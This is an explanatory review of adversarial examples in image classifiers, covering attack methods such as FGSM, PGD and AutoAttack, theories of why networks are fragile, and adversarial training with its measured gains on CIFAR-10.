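# Adversarial fragility of neural networks and whether weight-space geometry can reduce it

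## What is an adversarial example, and how is robustness measured?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier mislabels it, even though a person would still give it the correct label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They added faint patterns to ordinary photographs, and AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled the altered images as ostriches.

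The weakness matters to anyone who runs a spam filter or a malware detector, since an attacker may profit from its errors. It also matters where nobody attacks, because random tests can miss rare failures that a deliberate search may find. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) notes that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of catching the failure.

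The best-tested defences change the inputs a network trains on. Some researchers instead study whether certain settings of the network's weights make it more resistant to attack. Judging either approach requires knowing what the attacker may change, what the attacker knows and what counts as a failure.

### Inputs, weights and loss

A classifier is a function f(x; w) of an input x and a set of weights w. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, x consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, with three colour values for each of 32 × 32 pixels. Training adjusts the weights, which often number in the millions. The network computes one score, or logit, for each class, and the class with the highest score is the predicted label. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

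The loss L(f(x; w), y) measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct label. It is about 0.01 when that probability is 99%, and about 4.6 when it is 1%.

Training changes the weights w to lower the loss on fixed data, while an attack changes the input x to raise the loss with w fixed. Backpropagation computes the gradients for both, in weight space for training and in input space for an attack. A loss that changes little under small changes to w may still change a lot under small changes to x.

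### The definition and the budget

Szegedy and colleagues posed the attacker's task as a constrained minimisation. Given an image x and a wrong label l, find the smallest perturbation δ that produces this label:

minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ; w) = l and x + δ ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here f is the predicted label, and the last condition keeps every pixel value within the allowed range. Solving the problem exactly is impractical, so they approximated the solution with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one small network had a test error of 1.64%. Perturbations with an average size of 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. Larger random noise, of size 0.1, caused no errors in the same network, so the damage depends far more on the direction of the change than on its size.

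Most later work fixes the size in advance and asks how much harm fits inside it:

maximise L(f(x + δ; w), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The perturbation budget ε has meaning only with a specified norm. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, so an attacker can alter every pixel, each by at most ε. The l2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the summed squares, so an attacker can spread the change evenly across the pixels or concentrate it in a few.

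*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, adopted the CIFAR-10 budgets that earlier papers had established, 8/255 for l-infinity and 0.5 for l2. Image files store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so the l-infinity budget lets each value shift by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. Each budget allows some changes that the other forbids. Changing all 3,072 values in an image by 8/255 stays within the l-infinity budget, but the change has an l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget. Changing a single value by 0.5 stays within the l2 budget but is about 16 times the l-infinity budget.

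Researchers choose these limits so that the true label should not change within them. The limits are conventions, and real attackers need not respect them. For example, rotating a picture slightly may exceed both limits and fool the network without fooling a person. Carlini and colleagues defend the limits as a necessary test, since a network that fails against small, well-defined perturbations will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones too.

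Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Computing it exactly is intractable for networks of useful size, but an attack gives an upper bound. Each adversarial example the attack finds proves that the network is not robust on that input, while an input that survives may still be vulnerable to a better attack.

### From one gradient step to many

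Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which replaces the slow search by a single calculation. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input lists, for every pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value went up. FGSM keeps only the signs and moves every value by the full budget in the harmful direction:

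x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x; w), y))

If the loss were exactly linear around x, no other perturbation within the same l-infinity budget could increase it more than the fast gradient sign method does, because each input value contributes separately and the method changes each one by the maximum allowed in the direction that raises the loss. With a budget of 0.25 on MNIST, the method raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9% and that of a stronger neural network to 89.4%. Goodfellow and colleagues took this as support for their view that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly.

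Where the loss curves, one long step can overshoot. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made projected gradient descent (PGD) the usual remedy. The attack runs as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and take a small step of size α along its signs.
3. Project back: pull any value that has strayed more than ε from the original, or outside the legal range, to the nearest allowed value.
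4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a fixed number of rounds.

In one line, with Π for the projection:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x⁽ᵗ⁾; w), y)) )

For an l2 budget, the attacker scales the gradient to unit length instead of taking signs, and the projection shrinks any perturbation that exceeds the budget. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and a step size of 2 on the 0–255 scale, with 7 steps during training and 20 in their hardest test. They also restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, and they conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better.

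### AutoAttack

The conjecture held up well for their own network but poorly for many others. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced two of PGD's failures to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. The problem with the loss appears when all of a network's scores are multiplied by a large constant. No label changes, but the probability of the predicted class rounds to one and the gradient rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. On one published CIFAR-10 defence, Croce and Hein made the attack work again by dividing the scores by a constant.

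AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings. Two are versions of PGD that start with a large step and halve it when progress stalls. One of these uses cross-entropy, and the other uses a loss that doesn't change when the model's outputs are rescaled and targets nine wrong classes in turn. The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that moves the input into another class. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients. It tries random changes and keeps those that bring the input closer to being misclassified, with up to 5,000 queries per image. An input counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

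Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models with deterministic outputs. In 48 cases it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 of them. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89.48% accuracy against the cross-entropy version of PGD and 0% against the other version. AutoAttack also needs no tuning, so it was an obvious choice for a standard test, and RobustBench adopted it. The RobustBench leaderboard excludes some defences on which standard attacks are unreliable, such as networks with random components.

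AutoAttack remains the usual standard in 2026, though Croce and Hein offered it only as a minimal test. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object to testing at a single budget, because robust accuracy falls along a curve as ε grows and the curves of two models can cross. When they varied the l2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking. Their own attack ensembles, which can run for longer, matched or beat AutoAttack on up to 10 of 13 defences under l-infinity. An AutoAttack score is therefore a good upper bound on robust accuracy at one budget, though it is sometimes slightly too high.

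### What the attacker knows

The same network can appear almost immune or highly vulnerable, depending on the attack. Mądry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network after adversarial training, which means training on inputs perturbed to maximise the network's current loss. The perturbation budget was 8/255 throughout.

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on an ordinarily trained copy | 86.0% |
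| PGD, 7 steps, computed on a separately trained robust copy | 64.2% |
| FGSM, computed on the network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps, computed on the network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps, computed on the network itself | 45.8% |

AutoAttack later brought the figure for the group's CIFAR-10 model to 44.04%.

The last three rows are white-box attacks, in which the attacker has the target's weights and gradients. Security researchers prefer this assumption because a defence that depends on a hidden design fails once somebody discovers it. A successful white-box attack proves that the model is vulnerable within the budget. If the attack fails, a stronger one might still succeed, so how much the failure tells us about robustness depends on the strength of the attack.

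In a transfer attack, the attacker computes the example on another model, the surrogate, and applies it unchanged. A successful attack shows that keeping the weights secret does not protect the network, but a failed one is very weak evidence of robustness. The network in the 86.0% row still had adversarial examples for about half of the images, but they were different from the ones that fooled the surrogate. Similarly, a defence that moves a network's weights may stop examples computed on the old weights from working, yet leave just as many new ones.

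Query-based attackers can send inputs to the target model and see either its scores or only its labels. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, combined queries with transfer. They sent synthetic images to a classifier hosted by MetaMind, trained a substitute model on the labels it returned, and computed adversarial examples on the substitute. MetaMind's classifier mislabelled 84.24% of them. A query-based attack may fail only because the attacker ran out of queries.

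An adaptive attack is designed with full knowledge of the defence it targets. It is the most demanding test of a defence and the hardest to standardise. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, almost all of which had already been tested against some adaptive attack by their own designers. They broke all thirteen, usually with a simpler attack than the designers had tried, and concluded that designing adaptive attacks cannot be automated. That conclusion is starting to look outdated. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported that agents built on early-2025 language models broke 13% to 21% of real defences without human help. Surviving an adaptive attack doesn't prove that a defence is robust, but there is hardly any evidence of robustness if a defence has never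 faced one.

### Gradient masking

An attack is like climbing a hill in fog, where the height of the ground is the loss. The attacker starts at the clean image and tries to get as high as possible without going farther than distance ε, but can feel only the slope underfoot. On ordinary ground, that slope leads uphill. A small ditch around the starting point makes the slope point the wrong way, so an attacker who follows it stays low even though the high ground is still within ε.

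Gradient masking is apparent robustness that arises because the gradients are useless to the attacker, even though adversarial examples still exist. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) reports it in a large image classifier trained against single-step attacks. The loss curved so sharply close to the image that the gradient there did not show how the loss changed further away. Single-step examples computed on the network itself gave an error rate of 26.6%, while examples computed on a different, undefended network gave 36.3%. Normally a network's own examples are more effective, and for a comparable network without the defence they gave 69.6%, against 43.8% for transferred examples. Transferred examples can work because the loss is high in roughly the same places for both networks.

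Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, who traced the apparent strength of several prominent defences to this effect, drew up five warning signs:

- One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the gradients do better than white-box attacks.
- An unlimited budget does not bring success to 100%.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient-based attacks miss.
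- A larger budget does not raise the success rate.

Any of these is good reason for suspicion, but their absence does not prove that a defense is robust. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warned of this in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, after other researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test.

### Label flips and rises in loss

Robust accuracy counts a failure when the label changes. Theorems about the geometry of the loss usually need another definition, because a label jumps from one class to another while the loss varies continuously. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, set the two side by side. With τ for the tolerated rise in loss, they amount to this:

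- **Label-flip robustness:** every x′ within distance ε of x receives the same label as x.
- **Loss-change robustness:** for every x′ within distance ε of x, L(f(x′; w), y) − L(f(x; w), y) ≤ τ.

For an arbitrary τ, the label can flip without the loss rising by more than τ, and the loss can rise by more than τ without a flip. If the probability of the correct class drops from 99% to 60%, the loss rises by about 0.5 but the label stays the same. In a two-class problem, a drop from 51% to 49% flips the label while raising the loss by only 0.04. With k classes, a rise in cross-entropy of more than log(k), about 2.3 for CIFAR-10, always causes a flip, because the correct class then has a probability below 1/k and some other class must have a higher one. A rise of at most τ can't cause a flip if the clean loss plus τ is below log(2), about 0.69, because the correct class then keeps more than half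 of the probability.

Between those limits, the loss does not determine the predicted label, and averaging the loss can mislead further. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded how the loss rose during PGD attacks on small networks that classify pictures of clothing. The average loss curves were similar for adversarially trained networks with substantially different robust accuracies. The number of attack steps before the label changed distinguished these networks more clearly.

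## Why do trained networks fail under such small changes?

Researchers do not agree on why adversarial examples exist. Some explanations attribute them to arithmetic in high dimensions, some to the images, and others to how a network stores what it has learned. The cause matters for defence. If it lies in the data, every accurate classifier for those data will be vulnerable to some degree. But if it lies in the weights that training happens to produce, other weights might be just as accurate and less vulnerable.

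### Many small changes that add up

The simplest explanation, proposed by Goodfellow and colleagues, is that networks behave too linearly. If a classifier's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, the fast gradient sign method shifts that score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, because every input change pushes the score in the same direction.

Take the 3,072 inputs of a CIFAR-10 image and the usual budget of 8/255, and suppose that all weights have the same size m and differ only in sign:

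- **Every change aligned with its weight:** 3,072 × 8/255 × m ≈ 96m
- **Signs chosen at random:** √3,072 × 8/255 × m ≈ 1.7m, typically

When the signs are random, most of the changes cancel, and their combined effect grows only with the square root of the number of inputs. The aligned change is about 55 times as strong, even though no pixel changes by more. For a photograph with 150,528 values, a common input size for larger image classifiers, it is 388 times as strong.

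The same thing happens under the l2 norm. *Origins of Low-Dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2023) analyzes a linear classifier whose inputs come from a standard Gaussian distribution. In 3,072 dimensions a typical input has length 55, yet a step of length 1 in the direction opposite the weight vector changes the label of 68% of the inputs on the positive side. An attacker confined to a random subspace of about 55 dimensions can change as many labels with a step of length about 7.4. Dohmatob et al. also note that untrained networks with random weights typically have adversarial examples at a distance about √d times smaller than the length of the input, where d is the input dimension. Training can leave some of this sensitivity in directions along which the training images do not vary.

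However, real differences between classes also add up across pixels. Suppose the average images of two classes differ by Δ at every pixel, always in the direction of the weight's sign. Their scores then lie 3,072 × m × Δ apart, and the attacker has to cover half of that gap. The number of inputs cancels out, so the attack works only if ε is larger than Δ/2. A linear score in high dimensions is therefore fragile only when it relies on tiny differences between classes, below about 16/255 per pixel for this budget.

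Gao, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility*, add that nearly every classifier, even a theoretically optimal one, does much worse under the worst perturbation than under a random one. This gap therefore can't explain why neural networks are so much more fragile than they need to be. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, measured the surface on which two classes have equal scores and found that adversarial training made it flatter and moved it further from the images. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, although a flat boundary is not the same as a linear score.

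### Fragile features that predict the label

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that tiny differences between classes may be worth using because they predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y · f(x) is positive on average. It is robustly useful if the average stays positive after an attacker has perturbed each image to make y · f(x) as small as possible. Useful features that aren't robustly useful are called non-robust. Training for accuracy encourages a network to use them as much as any other useful features.

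Their best-known experiment tests whether adversarial perturbations contain such features:

1. Take a training image, say of a dog, and choose a target class, say "cat".
2. Perturb the image slightly until an ordinary network labels it "cat". A person still sees a dog.
3. Store the perturbed image with the label "cat", and do the same for the rest of the training set.
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images, and test it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

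Nearly all the labels in the new training set look wrong to a person. But when the target classes were random, the network trained on it classified about 63% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly, against 10% for guessing. In a stricter version, all images of a class received the same wrong label. A network relying on the visible object would then have been wrong almost every time, but accuracy was still about 44%. The perturbations must therefore have contained patterns that predict the class in real photographs. This also explains why attacks made for one network can fool another, since networks trained on similar images learn many of the same patterns.

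The experiment doesn't show that all adversarial examples work this way. Gao and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Li and colleagues in which networks trained only on supposedly robust features were still highly fragile under stronger attacks. If non-robust features were the whole cause, those networks should have been robust. Gao and colleagues also question the division between robust and non-robust features. They argue that a non-robust feature can be part of a robust one, so removing it from the data would remove something a robust classifier needs.

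### High-dimensional geometry

Another argument does not depend on what networks learn. If points are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in 3,072 dimensions, and a classifier is wrong on 1% of them, then at least 99% of all points are within about 0.084 of an error. Two random points, by comparison, are typically 1.41 apart. Errors are this close because each coordinate of a random point has a typical size of only 1/√3,072, or 0.018, so nearly all of the sphere's surface lies close to any given equator. If the errors form a cap covering 1% of the surface, its edge is 0.042 above the equator. Extending the cap by 0.084 moves its edge to 0.042 below the equator, and it then covers 99% of the surface. Any other arrangement of the errors has at least as many points within that distance.

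*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, includes an informal theorem of this type that covers any classifier with better than 50% accuracy. It also gives the main objection, that real images have far more structure than points spread over a sphere. According to the book, the mechanism probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. Human perception supports this view, since it is evidence that a much more robust classifier of these images is possible. Such a classifier may exist but be too hard for practical algorithms to find.

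In experiments across several image datasets and types of network, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found that attacks became consistently easier as the input dimension rose (*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*). They leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, shift attention from the space of images to the region that a network assigns to each class. They started from random noise, changed it until a CIFAR-10 network was more than 90% confident of a chosen class, and collected many such images. They then estimated in how many directions the collection varies, using the participation ratio:

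dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance along one principal direction. The ratio is 1 if all the variation lies along one line, and equals the number of inputs if the variation is the same in every direction. For an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, each class region had a dimension of about 3,060 out of 3,072, while real photographs of a class had a dimension of about 10.

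A region that extends in almost every direction is close to every image. To make this precise, Salvatore and colleagues modelled the region as a d-dimensional ellipsoid in a D-dimensional space of images and derived the expected squared distance from a random point:

distance² ≈ (D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

Here R is the ellipsoid's root-mean-square radius. For D = 3,072, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional region to about 50 for a full-dimensional one. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower-dimensional regions, though even the most robust networks had regions of about 250 dimensions.

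The toy formula is far from explaining real attacks. A squared distance of 50 means an l2 length of about 7, which is 14 times the usual l2 budget for CIFAR-10. The measurements of distance and dimension on real networks also aren't independent. If a class region lies very close to random noise, the search stops almost where it began, so the collected images are still nearly pure noise, which varies in every direction. A short distance therefore raises the measured dimension, which makes their correlation weaker evidence of a cause than it looks.

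For each of 100 CIFAR-10 test images, Paiton and colleagues searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the label, then for the shortest one at right angles to it, and so on for up to 50 directions. Even the later perturbations were hard to see with an ordinary network, but with an adversarially trained one they became visible after about 20. The decision boundary also stayed close in most directions between those they had searched for. Adversarial examples thus fill broad, connected regions around an image, and a defence that removes a few of them leaves many others. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, formally distinguishes the existence of such regions from how easily a particular attack reaches them.

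### Feature compression

Gao and colleagues (ICLR 2026) compare networks with the best possible classifier for the same data. Their main theorem concerns an artificial problem with d training points in d dimensions, where each point is its own class and each coordinate is drawn independently from a standard Gaussian. The optimal classifier picks the nearest training point. With high probability, any two points are at least about √(2d) apart, so an attacker must move an input by about half that distance, √(d/2), to change the answer. In 3,072 dimensions this is about 39.

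The network in the theorem is linear and has d training points in d dimensions, one for each class. At each point it outputs 1 for the right class and 0 for every other. Its score for one class is therefore zero at the other d − 1 points, which leaves only one direction in which the score can vary. A typical point has length √d, or about 55 when d is about 3,000, but its component along this direction has an average length of only 0.8. Gao and colleagues call this feature compression. To change the prediction, an attacker only has to cancel that small component and add a small one along another class's direction. The perturbation needed has an average length below 3 however large d is, so the network's robustness relative to the optimal classifier shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

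The fragility depends heavily on requiring scores of exactly one and zero. The same linear network could instead score each class by taking the dot product of the input and that class's training point. At a training point, the correct class would then score about 3,072, and most others would score within about 100 of zero. This network would also label every training point correctly, but an attacker would need a perturbation of roughly √(d/2), as with the optimal classifier. So robust weights exist for the same data and architecture, and the theorem matters in practice only if training tends to find fragile solutions like the one it describes.

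Gao and colleagues prove similar results for deeper linear networks, and for a two-class problem with 2ᵈ points. For non-linear networks, their theorem covers only small movements around a point, and they must model the gradients as random vectors to get the 1/√d ratio. They acknowledge that the theory does not yet cover more general data, architectures and training methods.

Their experiments fit the theory best where the data match its assumptions. They trained 50 linear networks on the two-class problem in 12 dimensions. Among the 18 that fitted the data perfectly and had weights close to the predicted ones, the change needed to fool the network was on average 36% as large as the change needed to fool the optimal classifier. The theory predicted 33%.

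The evidence from images is thinner. The paper compared four pictures of English springer spaniels from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, each with the nearest picture of an Afghan hound. A perturbation of 6% to 8% of half the distance between the two pictures was enough to change the label. But that distance is a poor measure of how much change a person would tolerate, because the photographs also differ in pose and background. The MNIST comparison is more meaningful because it blocked out part of a handwritten 7 to turn it into a 1. For five such images, the attack needed between 25% and 82% of half the distance. The larger figures may be partly due to the fast gradient sign method, which does not find the smallest perturbation. Even so, feature compression looks more like one contributor than the "root cause" in the paper's title.

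### Features in superposition

Networks often have to represent more features than they have dimensions. ResNet-18, a common image classifier, distinguishes 1,000 ImageNet classes using 512 internal numbers. A 512-dimensional space can hold at most 512 directions at right angles to one another, so the directions of some features must partly overlap. Researchers call this superposition.

Let h be the network's internal state, aᵢ the strength of feature i and vᵢ its direction, with length 1. Reading off feature j gives

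vⱼ · h = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ (vⱼ · vᵢ), summed over all i ≠ j

The total interference from other features stays small on ordinary images because few features are active at once. An attacker can activate many of them slightly, in a combination that real images never produce, so that the interference adds up.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition affects adversarial vulnerability in 30 small models. They varied superposition by changing how often each feature occurs in the data, because models pack rare features more tightly. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where features sat in opposite pairs.

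Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, built a task in which the correct answer can be computed after any perturbation. Each input is evidence for one class, and the correct label is the class with the most total evidence. The network must represent k classes in m internal dimensions. When m equalled k, the network kept the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example, because any change large enough to alter the prediction also altered the correct answer. With two dimensions and a fixed limit on perturbation size, robust accuracy fell from 100% with two classes to 56% with eight.

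They also derived the most damaging perturbation from the network's weights, and PGD found nearly the same one, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97. This agreement is not very surprising, because in a linear network the derived perturbation is the gradient of the difference between two scores, and PGD follows gradients. The transfer results are more informative. When the inputs were independent, separately trained networks arranged their features differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. Strong correlations between inputs made every network arrange its features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred.

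Stevinson and colleagues then narrowed the last layer before the class scores in vision transformers, a newer type of image classifier. When that layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack would affect the scores of classes other than its source and target (correlation 0.89). With ten dimensions, the correlation dropped to 0.16. They found a similar pattern without a narrow layer when they increased weight decay, a training setting that keeps weights small. The effective number of dimensions fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79.

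Vulnerability changed much less. Under l-infinity perturbations of up to 0.05, networks with a ten-dimensional layer kept 10.5% of their clean accuracy and those with two dimensions kept 4.9%. Most of the fragility therefore remained even when each class had its own direction in the last layer. Earlier layers may still contain superposition, but their features are unknown and much harder to test. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples.

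Superposition may also be linked to non-robust features. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, argues that adversarial training makes a network drop non-robust features, so it has fewer features to store and they overlap less. In the experiments, the dropped features had overlapped more with other features than the retained ones did. If this is right, adversarial training acts on both causes, and we can't infer from its success which matters more.

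### Data or trained solution?

The argument from spheres and the theory of non-robust features both attribute fragility mainly to the data. On an evenly covered sphere, any classifier that makes some errors is vulnerable, whatever its weights. If fragile patterns predict labels, a network can ignore them only by giving up some accuracy. Either view leaves little room for a remedy that changes the weights but keeps the network's answers on ordinary images the same.

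Feature compression and the very high dimension of class regions are properties of the solution that training selects. The linear effect is too, to the extent that it depends on which pixels receive large weights. In superposition, how features overlap depends on correlations in the data as well as on the network's width and the weight decay.

The evidence so far suggests that fragility depends largely on the solution that training finds. Paiton and colleagues found that the training method affected the distance to the decision boundary much more than the architecture or test accuracy did. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues examined had no robust accuracy, while the network that Mądry and colleagues trained adversarially kept 44% at the same perturbation budget. The adversarially trained network's clean accuracy was about 7 percentage points lower, which is expected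 if part of a network's accuracy depends on fragile features.

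## How does adversarial training work, and how robust are the best models now?

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst version of each image that an attacker could make within the budget. Mądry and colleagues wrote the goal as a minimisation with a maximisation inside it:

minimise over w: the average over (x, y) of max L(f(x + δ; w), y), with the maximum taken over all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked images. PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so a low loss on the attacked images does not guarantee that the network is robust.

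### One training step

1. Draw a batch of images with their labels, for example 128 of them.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on every image.
3. Compute the network's loss on the perturbed images, using the original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

The next batch needs a fresh attack on the new weights.

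Step 4 treats the perturbations as constants, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this if the loss is continuously differentiable and the attack has found the true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for real networks, but the loss on perturbed images still fell steadily in Mądry and colleagues' experiments.

The results of those experiments also depended on the strength of the attack and the size of the network. Networks trained on FGSM examples at the full budget resisted that narrow set of perturbations but had no robustness to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, even though they could learn the ordinary task. A robust network has to separate whole boxes around the images instead of single points, which takes a more complicated decision boundary.

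The attack also accounts for most of the training time. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the ten-step attack common in later work makes each training iteration take nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. A single-step attack takes much less compute but can cause catastrophic overfitting, in which the network resists the training attack but loses nearly all its robustness to stronger ones. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports an example on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 12/255, where a network trained with plain FGSM had 80% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. A variant that adds stronger random noise before the step had 30% robust accuracy but only 63% clean accuracy.

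You and Lee (2025), in *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness*, keep the cheap attack and change the loss instead. With z for the network's scores on the clean image and z′ for its scores on the perturbed one, they prove that

L(z′, y) ≤ L(z, y) + (z′ − z) · ∇L(z, y) + ¼‖z′ − z‖²

and train on the right-hand side. The first term rewards clean accuracy. The other two penalise changes in the scores, especially changes in the direction that raises the loss. This made several single-step methods more robust with little extra training time.

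### TRADES

The objective above mixes two kinds of failure. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated them:

robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of unperturbed inputs that the network gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each:

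minimise over w: the average of L(f(x; w), y) + (1/λ) · max L(f(x; w), f(x + δ; w))

The second term compares the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed images and doesn't use the label, so it also works on unlabelled images. The attack that finds the perturbed image has to start from a slightly noisy copy of the clean one, because at the clean image the two outputs are the same and the gradient is zero.

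The factor 1/λ, which later papers usually call β, is the weight on the second term. Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with different values of this factor and tested each network with 20-step PGD at a budget of 0.031, just under 8/255.

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 48.2% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

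As the factor grows, each point of robust accuracy gained comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Increasing the factor from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by about 4 points and raises robust accuracy by 18, while increasing it from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by about 5 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6.

With a larger network and a factor of 6, TRADES reached 56.6% under PGD and, in later tests, 53.08% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack score is about 9 points higher than that of Mądry and colleagues' network, which is listed on the leaderboard with the same architecture. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites later work by Li and colleagues in which TRADES showed gradient masking under certain settings, so PGD alone is not a safe test of it.

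### More images and larger networks

Since TRADES, most of the progress has come from data and scale. The RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, with an l-infinity budget of 8/255, records the main steps:

| Year | What was new | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | PGD adversarial training | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69% | 59.53% |
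| 2020 | Extra photographs and a much larger network | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic images | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million images from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic images and a still larger network | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Several of these steps changed more than one thing, but other entries on the leaderboard help separate the effects. A network with the same architecture as the 2020 one, but trained without the extra photographs, reached only 57.14%, almost 9 points less. The 2021 project trained three networks of different sizes with 100 million synthetic images each. The smallest reached 58.50%, the middle one 63.38% and the largest 66.10%.

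The synthetic images come from diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic pictures. These models learned from the CIFAR-10 training photographs, so it is surprising how much their output helps. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a vision transformer on different mixtures of real and synthetic images. With only real photographs, it had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under 40-step PGD. With only synthetic images, the figures were 94.4% and 73.6%, and a mixture with 90% synthetic images did very slightly better. Synthetic images probably help in part by reducing robust overfitting, in which a network that repeatedly sees the same few images becomes robust on those images but not on new ones.

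### Scaling laws and a predicted ceiling

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this could go. They trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 to 316 million weights, on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality, and fitted a formula for the loss:

L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training images. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and unlimited data. B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic images match real ones.

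The fit implies that, with good synthetic images, network size and data set size should grow at about the same rate as each other when compute increases. By that standard, the previous record holder was too large for its data. With the same training compute, a network with 79 million weights beat that 267-million-weight network by about 1 point. A larger run then reached the 73.71% in the table above.

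Even with perfect synthetic data, robust accuracy is forecast to level off near 90%. Reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, hundreds of millions of times the compute used to train the study's best network.

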